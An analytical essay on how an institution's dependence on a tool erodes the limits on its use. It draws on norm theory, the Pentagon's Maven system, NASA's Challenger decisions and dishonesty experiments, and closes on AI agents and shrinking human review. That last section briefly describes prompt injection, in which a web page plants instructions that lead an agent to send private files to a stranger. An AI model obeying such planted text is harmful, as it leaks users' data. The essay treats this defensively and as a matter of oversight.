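# How Institutional Dependence on a Capability Erodes Limits on Its Use

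## What norms are and how they weaken

In July 2001, US Secretary of State Colin Powell publicly opposed Israel's targeted killings, the planned killing of named people without any court's involvement. Within a few years, the United States was running the largest such programme "by a vast margin", according to Banka and Quinn's *Killing Norms Softly* (2018), while its own ban on assassination formally remained in place.

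That reversal follows a common pattern. An organisation adopts a powerful tool under strict limits, comes to rely on it, and some years later accepts uses it had ruled out. The tool can be an armed drone, a store of phone records or an AI model, and the organisation can be an army or a software company. It is still unclear how much of the change comes from the reliance itself and how much from fear, politics or plain choice.

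### The basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable for a given kind of actor, whether or not anyone has written it down. This is close to the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which most later work on the subject starts from. Approval and disapproval are essential to a norm. If the people in an office all eat lunch at noon but don't think worse of a colleague who eats at two, eating at noon is a habit rather than a norm.

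Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that people feel they owe. For example, the United States explained why it kept using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. Criticism of other people's conduct is also evidence. Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* quotes a State Department spokesman who said that Washington had made its opposition clear "publicly and privately". A fully accepted norm leaves less evidence because nobody thinks to question it. This makes decline harder to measure, since silence can mean either full compliance or that people no longer object to violations.

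A capability is a tool or system together with the people, data and authority needed to use it. An armed drone is not a capability in this sense if it has no trained crew, no list of targets and no legal permission to fire. A use limit is a stated rule about what people may do with a capability, who may use it, or whose approval they need first. Use limits and norms overlap only partly. A contract clause that nobody on the customer's side has read is a use limit but not a norm. Soldiers may also share a norm, such as a firm expectation about how to treat prisoners, that appears in none of their orders.

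Dependence is the degree to which an organisation would fail at its tasks or suffer serious harm if it lost a capability. Frequency of use is a poor guide to dependence. An office that opens its calendar program every hour may be able to replace it within a week, but a hospital may be unable to do without a backup generator it needs twice in ten years.

Norm erosion is the gradual loss of a norm's scope or force, so that people come to accept what they once treated as forbidden. Scope is the range of conduct the norm covers, and force is how serious the consequences are for someone who breaks it. One can shrink while the other stays the same. For example, a newspaper may still sack any reporter who invents a quotation but no longer object when reporters tidy quotations up.

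### Text, meaning and practice

A written rule has a text, a meaning accepted by the people under it, and a record of what they do. Reinterpretation changes what the rule permits by changing what its terms mean, while the text stays the same. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), expect most slow change to start in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

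They give several reasons why a gap always remains between a rule and how it is applied. No rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and its drafters can't foresee how later generations will use it. Franklin Roosevelt financed US Social Security through contributions so that populists could not expand it recklessly. Long after that threat had passed, the same arrangement protected the scheme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Rules also depend on unwritten understandings, and once those fade, a determined person can follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

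The people who apply a rule often didn't write it, and their interpretation can broaden the rule as well as narrow it. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it deliberately made the agency weak. But officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the country ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

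Mahoney and Thelen doubt that formal wording, however tight, ever removes ambiguity. *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) examines cases where a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. In these cases, a precise norm in changing surroundings is abolished because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings escapes abolition. Precision therefore seems to prevent quiet reinterpretation but make outright collapse more likely. That trade-off may be worthwhile for anyone who wants warning that a limit is being lost, because people notice a collapse.

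### How norms rise and how they decline

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, try to persuade others. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who lived through the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for the neutrality of wounded soldiers and the medics who treat them. He helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

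If enough states accept the idea, usually at least a third of them, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades. Governments then adopt it with little pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, fit in, and think well of themselves. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the final stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm. Much of this happens through professional training, as doctors and soldiers absorb the values of their profession along with its skills.

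Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens when it does. Their model is about states, but they point to similar dynamics inside countries, such as Southern gentlemen in the United States giving up duelling. That gives some reason to apply the model to an agency or a firm, though the one-third threshold probably doesn't carry over.

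The model ends at internalisation and does not cover how a norm might later weaken. Ryder McKeown studied that decline through American treatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Norm regress* (2007) argued that senior members of the Bush administration acted as "norm revisionists", who recast torture as a necessary tool until much of the country accepted it. According to Banka and Quinn's summary of McKeown's later article on the same case, officials first quietly change policy away from compliance. A struggle follows in public and within government institutions. If the new conduct wins wide acceptance, the old norm goes through a crisis of legitimacy and expires.

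The two sequences differ in how much publicity they need at the start. Dunant needed it because a norm can't bind people who haven't heard of it, whereas a revisionist inside a government can begin with an internal memo. By the time the open struggle starts, the new conduct may already have staff, a budget and a record of results, so the norm's defenders have to argue for ending an existing practice rather than against starting a new one.

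McKeown's evidence for the last stage is thinner. Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), objected that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other governments was a better measure of an international norm. Percy and Sandholtz go further in *Why norms rarely die* (2022), which re-examines four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm of declaring war. They argue that none of the four had died. In their view, norms become obsolete, or people replace or modify them, and a norm can survive a great deal of disobedience.

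This is a good argument against saying that norms die, but a weaker one against saying that they erode, which means only that they lose scope or force. Percy and Sandholtz themselves write that US interrogation practice created exclusions and narrowed the definition of torture, and a narrower definition reduces the norm's scope. McKeown's quiet departure and open contest still describe reasonably well how decline begins, though it seems rarely to end in expiry.

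### Four forms of gradual change

McKeown's sequence follows the politics. Mahoney and Thelen look at what happens to the rule itself, and they distinguish four forms.

- Displacement: new rules push out old ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as in China, where markets grew up beside the state-run economy and drew more and more people away from it.
- Layering: people add new rules on top of the old ones, which stay in place. A school system that introduces vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools, but the vouchers may gradually undermine the way those schools get their pupils and money.
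- Drift: the rule stays the same while the world around it moves, and nobody updates it. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by failing to reassign parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities.
- Conversion: the rule stays the same and people put it to a new purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and turned over many years into a general community organisation.

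The likely form of change depends on whether the rule's defenders can block changes and how much discretion the people applying it have. Where defenders are weak, challengers can replace a strict rule outright (displacement) or turn a loose one to new ends (conversion). Strong defenders can usually prevent both, but they often can't prevent additions to a strict rule (layering) or neglect of a loose one (drift). A use limit with strong defenders and unchanged text may therefore be weaker than it looks. Checking the text will reveal displacement and perhaps layering, but it will miss drift and conversion because they don't change the wording.

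### Telling erosion from revision

Some of these changes are improvements, and calling a change "erosion" can imply a judgment that nobody has argued for. Pratt (2019) makes this point in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*. The Americans who defended harsh interrogation argued that their methods weren't torture, not that torture was acceptable. Defenders of private military contractors likewise accept the ban on mercenaries but deny that contractors are mercenaries. A scholar who calls either case erosion takes a side in the dispute being studied.

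One way around the problem is to ask how the new reading came about, not whether it is correct. If someone announced the change, argued for it, and got approval from a person or body entitled to give it, the change was a revision, and it was justified in the thin sense that it followed these steps. If conduct has shifted and most of these steps are missing, erosion is a fair description. Pratt's objection still has some force, because people who insist that nothing has changed will also say that there was nothing to announce. It helps to check what the same institution said about the same conduct before it had the tool.

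| | Text of the rule | Accepted meaning | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple violation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Departs from the rule, and others object |
| Open repeal | Struck out | Lapses with the text | Free to change |
| Erosion | Usually unchanged | Narrows without a decision | Departs from the old meaning, and objections fade |
| Justified revision | Amended or openly reread | Changes by a decision | Follows the decision |

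The speed of a change doesn't determine whether it counts as revision. The British House of Lords lost many of its powers in 1911 and gained life peers in 1958, and over a century it became a very different body. Those reforms count as revision because Parliament debated and passed them. Japan's neglected constituencies fail the test because the value of a vote changed without anyone deciding to change it. The employment commission mostly passes because lawyers argued the cases in open court and judges had the authority to interpret the statute, though Congress had plainly intended something weaker. A change can also pass one part of the test and fail another. Banka and Quinn note that a US president may lawfully amend an executive order without telling the public, which meets the requirement of authority but not that of announcement.

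Postema, in *Constitutional Norms*, distinguishes people who merely infringe a norm from entrepreneurs who want to reform it and saboteurs who want to destroy it. An infringer who hides the breach or apologises for it leaves the norm about as strong as before. Conduct presented as obedience is more troublesome. Chafetz and Pozen argue in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* that norms in American constitutional practice give way mainly through readings "held out as compliant" that constrain officials less and less.

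Scholars disagree about whether openness protects a norm. Carpenter distinguished claiming that a norm no longer applies from breaking it and denying the breach. If McKeown is right that the open claim does more harm, campaigners who force a government to state its position may lead it to publicly assert a right to do what they oppose. Chafetz and Pozen argue that under some conditions subtle revision is more worrying than open defiance. Neither side has much systematic evidence, but opponents can at least contest an open claim, while they may not learn of a quiet reinterpretation for years.

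The test also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Crooked Timber's *Democracy Is Norm Erosion* (2018) points out that abolitionists had to polarise the United States to end slavery, which many people at the time thought entirely proper. Suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes. They acted in public and gave their reasons, but they lacked the approval of the authorities they were trying to influence. A legislature can also approve something dreadful after a full debate.

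A requirement for approval works as a limit only if the approver is able to refuse. This weakness matters most where an organisation relies on the tool. A minister may have the legal right to reject a new use of a system and still approve it, because the department can no longer do its work without the system or the people who run it.

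## How dependence raises the cost of keeping a limit

Most use limits date from the start of a project, when they are easy to obey because the organisation can still do its work the old way. They become harder to obey as people rearrange their work around the tool, so a minister who can't keep a limit today could often have kept it a few years earlier.

### How dependence forms

Suppose a tax office buys a program that flags returns likely to contain fraud. The director promises that an inspector will read every flagged return before anyone writes to the taxpayer. In a one-district pilot, the program finds more fraud than the inspectors had found alone. Keeping the promise adds almost no work, because those inspectors already read returns all day.

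The director extends the program to the whole country. Inspectors stop choosing returns themselves and start each morning with the program's list. The older inspectors, who could spot a false invoice unaided, retire, and their replacements learn to work from the list. The finance ministry counts the extra revenue in next year's budget, and the manager who ran the pilot becomes deputy director. Other agencies start to build on the results. Customs officers, for example, begin using the program's scores to choose which lorries to search. US intelligence agencies similarly rely on communications gathered under Section 702, a surveillance law.

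The office now has more flagged returns than ever and fewer people who can judge them. If it switched the program off, it would miss its revenue target, and the customs officers, who made no promise about inspectors, would lose their scores too. The promise hasn't changed, but keeping it now means hiring inspectors or letting some fraud go.

Dependence on a tool makes a limit on it harder to keep only when the limit gets in the way of something the organisation has come to need, which in the tax office is getting through the list quickly. A hospital that can't function without electronic records can still easily refrain from selling them to advertisers, since it doesn't depend on those sales.

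### Wanting a resource and lacking alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined A's dependence on B as increasing with how much A wants what B controls and decreasing with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. The tax office became more dependent on the program because higher revenue targets made it want the program's results more, and retirements removed the other way of getting them.

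In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this thinking to organisations. They considered how important a resource is, how much discretion others have over its allocation and use, and how few suppliers control it. A resource's importance depends partly on how much of it the organisation uses and partly on whether the organisation could carry on without it.

If dependence gives the other party power, it matters who set the limit. A customer who depends on a supplier should be more careful to obey the supplier's limits, provided the supplier can actually cut the customer off. When an organisation sets its own limit, as the tax office did, growing dependence makes the limit harder to obey without giving anyone new power to punish a lapse. Suppliers also depend on their customers. One of Pfeffer and Salancik's case studies is about the American government's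 control over its defence contractors, and a company that depends on one customer's orders will hesitate to refuse them.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses the worry that resource dependence has become little more than an appealing metaphor. The same worry applies to limits on use, because anyone can blame a broken limit on dependence afterwards. A fair test needs evidence of how much the organisation depended on the tool before the limit was broken.

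### Why dependence tends to grow

Emerson's definition describes how dependent someone is at a given moment. Research on increasing returns helps explain why dependence so often grows. A process has increasing returns if each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this in competition between technologies and identified four conditions that encourage it: high set-up costs, learning through use, advantages in using what others use, and a tendency to back whichever option people expect to win.

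The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the idea to government in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000). He illustrates it with an urn holding one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first ball is red, and reaches 3/4 if the second is too. The mix eventually settles, but nobody can predict where, and the first few draws affect the result far more than later ones.

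According to Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this because it requires collective action, is dense with institutions, lets people use authority to gain more power, and is complex and opaque. He writes that some courses of action "can be almost impossible to reverse". Of his reasons, opacity seems the most relevant to the tax office. A company with poor software may lose customers to a rival, but the tax office has no rival, and nobody can easily tell how much fraud its inspectors would have found without the program.

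### Losing the fallback

Organisations rarely switch a tool off to test whether their staff can still manage without it, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, as part of a trial that assigned some examinations to be done with AI and others without it. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

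The drop was 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and he suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

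Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed in the second. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Their skills may have declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else may have lowered detection that winter. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, which would have helped to settle this.

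If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it quickly, even though they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Occasional use of an old method may therefore not be enough for an organisation to keep it as a real alternative.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's dependence on the Maven Smart System grew much as the tax office's did, but on a far larger scale. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for objects of interest. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main supplier. Its Maven Smart System now combines intelligence from many sources on one map, suggests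 which weapon could hit a target, and lets the user order the strike.

The best public measure of how much Maven Smart System changed targeting work comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used it in exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An exercise is easier than a war, so the real reduction in staff may be smaller. But an army that has planned for 20 people can't return at short notice to a method that needs 2,000.

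In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the system. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) describes it as a "prototype" and records that the Army sought one bid and received one. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion. A defence official told DefenseScoop that regional commands were using the system more (*‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, 2025). The ceiling is the most the government can order, and the federal contracts database HigherGov lists only about $329 million in actual commitments.

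By then Maven had more than 20,000 users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the latest rise to the war with Iran, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Increasing returns therefore can't explain all the growth, because commanders at war had an urgent reason to want the system, whatever they had already invested in it.

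In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it formal approval, a place in the Pentagon's budget and more stable funding. He also promised rigorous testing and clearer accountability. But officials were to adjust the timetable if any part of the transition threatened to "negatively impact delivery" of the system to its users, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). That is reasonable in wartime, though it means new oversight arrangements could be delayed if they threatened to interrupt the service.

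Other parts of the military have built their own work on Maven. The Marine Corps requires units to file situation reports through an app housed in it, DefenseScoop reports. US European Command has used it to build a replacement for its older shared picture of operations. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and the military now uses it for logistics and budgeting as well as targeting. The Army is also building it into officer training. Instruction has to speed up because the system is reaching units so quickly, the training lead said in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army).

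Maven's spread is uneven, however, and user numbers alone are weak evidence of dependence. A spokesperson for Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven was one of several tools it used. The Pentagon has also managed to replace an important component, the AI developer Anthropic's model Claude, which ran Maven's language-model features. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch to another model on its classified networks. It began switching anyway after a dispute with Anthropic over use limits. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the department was preparing to finish moving all classified AI work to other models by October. The Pentagon had largely ended its dependence on Claude within months, but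 its dependence on Maven kept growing.

This evidence suggests that a rule requiring commanders to do some tasks without Maven would be much harder to follow in 2026 than in 2017. It does not show that anyone has broken a limit on the system.

### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a rising cost can end a limit by itself. Assume that an organisation keeps a limit for as long as the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the cost of obeying it:

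*probability of punishment × size of the sanction > cost of compliance*

Suppose staff at the tax office who skip the inspector's reading have a 0.3 chance of a 100-unit sanction, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The cost of compliance is the inspectors' time plus any revenue lost to delay, and it grows as the office comes to depend on the program.

| Year | Expected penalty | Cost of compliance | Margin | Does the limit hold? |
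|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | −10 | No |

The limit fails in the third year, although nobody cares less about taxpayers and the penalty is no lower. An auditor in the second year would have found perfect compliance even though the margin had already halved, so a clean record is weak evidence that a limit is safe.

To keep the limit in the third year, the authorities would have to raise the chance of punishment above 0.4 or the sanction above about 133. If the cost kept doubling, it would reach 160 in the fifth year, and a sanction of 100 wouldn't be enough even if punishment were certain. The office could instead hold the cost down by keeping enough trained inspectors, though it would have to pay for them in years when they seemed unnecessary.

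Most importantly, the model omits that many people keep rules because they think the rules are right. If that conviction is worth 15 units, the limit holds until the cost passes 45, so it survives the third year but not a fourth year at 80. Dependence may also weaken the conviction itself. Emerson described how people who depend on someone more powerful may change their values so that meeting that person's demands hurts less, which he called "cost reduction".

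Dependence can also change the penalty for breaking the limit. If the only serious sanction is to take the program away, a regulator may hesitate to impose it once public revenue depends on the program. A supplier who is willing to withdraw the program, however, has a stronger threat, because the office now has more to lose. The office could also ask parliament to lift the rule openly, which would revise the limit rather than breach it.

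The model also treats the office as one person who weighs every consequence, but the manager who saves time by skipping a reading may never face the sanction. People also don't always know when they are breaking a limit. An inspector who skims one return on a busy afternoon may not consider it a breach.

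## How small departures become the new standard

If the return the inspector skimmed turns out to be in order, skimming the next one seems safer. A year later, everyone in the office may use "reading" to mean a quick look. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly depart from a standard, no visible harm follows, and the departure becomes the standard. In Vaughan's account, people believe at each step that they are still keeping to the rules, so nobody has to weigh a penalty against a cost and drop the limit, as someone does in the model of rising costs.

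### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

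Vaughan used an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct almost ten years of decisions about the boosters. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She had expected to find that they had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

The engineers had originally predicted no damage to the boosters. When damage appeared, they went through much the same steps each time:

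1. Engineers inspect the boosters after a flight, find unexpected damage and classify it as an increased risk.
2. They trace the damage to a local cause, fix it, and use tests and calculations to estimate how much damage the joint can tolerate.
3. They reclassify the damage as an acceptable risk, and reviewers approve the next launch.
4. The shuttle returns safely, often with no booster damage at all.
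5. When damage appears again, perhaps slightly worse, engineers judge it against what they have already accepted.

Because of the fifth step, tolerance could grow a long way without anyone proposing a large change. Vaughan argues that the engineers would have had a clear warning if all the damage had appeared at once. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings they got were harder to read. A flight without damage often followed a damaged one, so the repair seemed to have worked. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected them to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

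NASA's formal Flight Readiness Review should have caught the danger posed by the O-rings. It had four levels, and participants were supposed to challenge each other's risk assessments. But the senior reviewers depended on the booster engineers for data and analysis, so they kept approving the engineers' conclusions. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for money and couldn't run independent tests. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". People throughout the agency knew about the O-rings, but those responsible for oversight couldn't see how serious the problem was.

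NASA depended on keeping up its launch schedule because it had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often. Vaughan considers this pressure critical, but she thinks it worked mostly by shaping what engineers and managers regarded as normal. NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. An organisation that depends on a tool may therefore still respond well to obvious dangers, but keep using the tool when a danger is uncertain.

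### Did the managers know?

Allinson (1998) rejects the word "mistake" in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, and argues that NASA knowingly chose a risky design and kept using it. Thiokol's booster design ranked lowest for engineering of the four submitted. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known how strongly the engineers objected. The middle managers broke no rule by failing to tell senior managers this, but Allinson does not accept that as a defence.

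He also draws on the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. NASA had been reassured by a supposed safety margin of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety margin, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. The 24 launches before Challenger's last flight had all avoided disaster, but this was only weak evidence for management's estimate. Even if Feynman was right and the risk was a thousand times higher than management thought, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

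Vaughan is more convincing about the years in which the damage accumulated than about the night before the launch, when engineers gave a direct warning that specified a temperature. Her account still helps explain why the warning failed, though it does less to excuse the managers' decision. According to Columbia Magazine, the engineers lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. After years of accepted damage, they had to prove that flying was dangerous, when they might once have asked for proof that it was safe.

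In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing. Foam had been coming off for years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003), it had broken away from one part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights with usable evidence. The board saw the same pattern as in the Challenger case. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, so it isn't quite independent confirmation. But the record of earlier foam losses doesn't depend on her interpretation.

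### Experiments with gradual misconduct

A case history of the shuttle programme can't prove that the small steps mattered, because nobody can rerun the programme with all the damage arriving at once. Psychologists have tried to test whether small steps matter in the laboratory.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the amount, which they believed might come from other players. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly thought it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so dishonesty brought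 little financial gain.

For half of the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The other half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. Both groups judged the same inflated estimates over the next six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. Even the abrupt group seemed to get used to the jump, since its approval rate rose from 3% in the first of those rounds to 37% in the last.

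In a second experiment, 74 people made their own estimates after seeing the inflated ones. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. The gradual group's judgement had apparently shifted, but its average guess was still far below the $14 that many of them had just approved.

These results are now weak evidence. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies. The replication failed, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also wrote that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* was the first in a series of posts alleging fraud in four other papers that Gino co-authored. Gino has denied wrongdoing.

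In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave participants problems to solve and chances to cheat for money. When the reward rose in steps, 50% cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last, according to Big Think. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated for $2.50. Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves into seeing a wrong act as acceptable. But the first group also had two rounds to learn that nobody would catch them, which could explain part of the gap.

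Neil Garrett and colleagues looked for an emotional reason that lies escalate in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016). They asked 80 volunteers to advise a partner on how much money a jar contained. When the volunteers stood to gain from exaggerating, they exaggerated more as the session went on. In the 25 who did the task in a brain scanner, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as they repeated their lies, and a larger fall predicted a larger increase in the next lie. The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so the evidence that lies escalated is stronger than the evidence that a weakening emotional response caused the escalation.

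In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked participants to sort dots into blue and not blue. When the researchers cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue, even after a warning or an offer of money for staying consistent. People also judged more research proposals unethical once clearly unethical ones became rare. This suggests that an organisation may start objecting to milder breaches of its use limits once serious ones become rare, which is the opposite of erosion. The effect could favour erosion where breaches become common, since people in one dot experiment narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became more frequent.

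### When a sudden leap is easier

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested the slippery slope in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) and found the reverse. Participants competed for a prize in a game and could bribe the official who decided the winner. Across four experiments, people were more likely to offer a severe bribe when the opportunity came right away than when they had first offered smaller ones. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so a larger prize doesn't explain the difference.

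The difference between this finding and the others probably depends on whether people recognise the first step as wrong. People know that even a small bribe is a bribe, so they have to justify each one in a series, whereas a single large bribe needs only one excuse. By contrast, estimating 40 cents too high, or accepting a seal with slightly more wear than last time, can pass for an honest judgement. Gradual change should therefore erode a standard most easily when the standard is a matter of degree, and less easily when people have a plain name for the forbidden act. This fits the trade-off in Panke and Petersohn's cases, where precise wording prevented quiet reinterpretation but left a norm more exposed to outright collapse.

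The experiments differ in other ways. Gino and Bazerman's participants judged other people's conduct, while Welsh's and Köbis's participants made their own choices. Welsh raised the reward at each step, and Köbis didn't. Nobody can tell from these studies alone which difference matters most.

### What a jar of pennies leaves out

Laboratory sessions are short, the sums of money are small, and each participant usually decides alone. An institution such as an agency that approves drone strikes has lawyers, records of earlier decisions, and officials who leave after a few years. Each of these could slow or speed up the shift from small departures to a new standard.

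A lawyer may notice that a proposed use exceeds the original permission, or may write the memo that makes that use look routine. Records let anyone compare current practice with the original rule, but an official who wants approval may look up only the most recent case. At NASA, careful records and formal reviews made each decision to accept damage seem better justified.

The effect of staff turnover is especially hard to study in experiments that test one person at a screen. New employees never have to get used to a lower standard, because it is the only one they have known. Garrett's explanation, that repetition dulls an individual's feelings, can't account for change across several generations of staff. But newcomers may also ask questions that longer-serving staff have stopped asking. Whether newcomers more often accept the lower standard or question it probably depends on whether anyone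 tells them what the rule used to require, and whether asking about it harms their careers.

Case studies of relaxed standards can overrepresent failures. Vaughan studied NASA because of the Challenger disaster, while engineers who relax an overcautious standard and turn out to be right are less likely to be studied. Widening a tolerance after good tests is ordinary learning, and from the inside it can look much like NASA's mistake. The difference is whether the experience tested the danger. Safe launches in warm weather, for example, provided little evidence about the risk of launching in the cold.

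### AI agents and shrinking review

In December 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page that tells it to send private files to a stranger. Developers know that models can follow such instructions. But most sessions end well, so companies start to treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security, and people check less of what their agents do.

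The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended Rehberger's essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. His concern is reasonable because even if one command in 1,000 would do serious damage, a user has about a 90% chance of seeing 100 harmless commands in a row.

Agents differ from O-rings in two ways. An attacker, unlike cold weather, can wait until users have stopped checking, which makes a clean record even less reassuring. But AI companies also keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a level of checking that was sensible a year ago may now be excessive. Rising autonomy alone therefore doesn't prove Rehberger's point.

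### Earned trust or lapsed checking

Users are giving AI agents more autonomy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user told it not to. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

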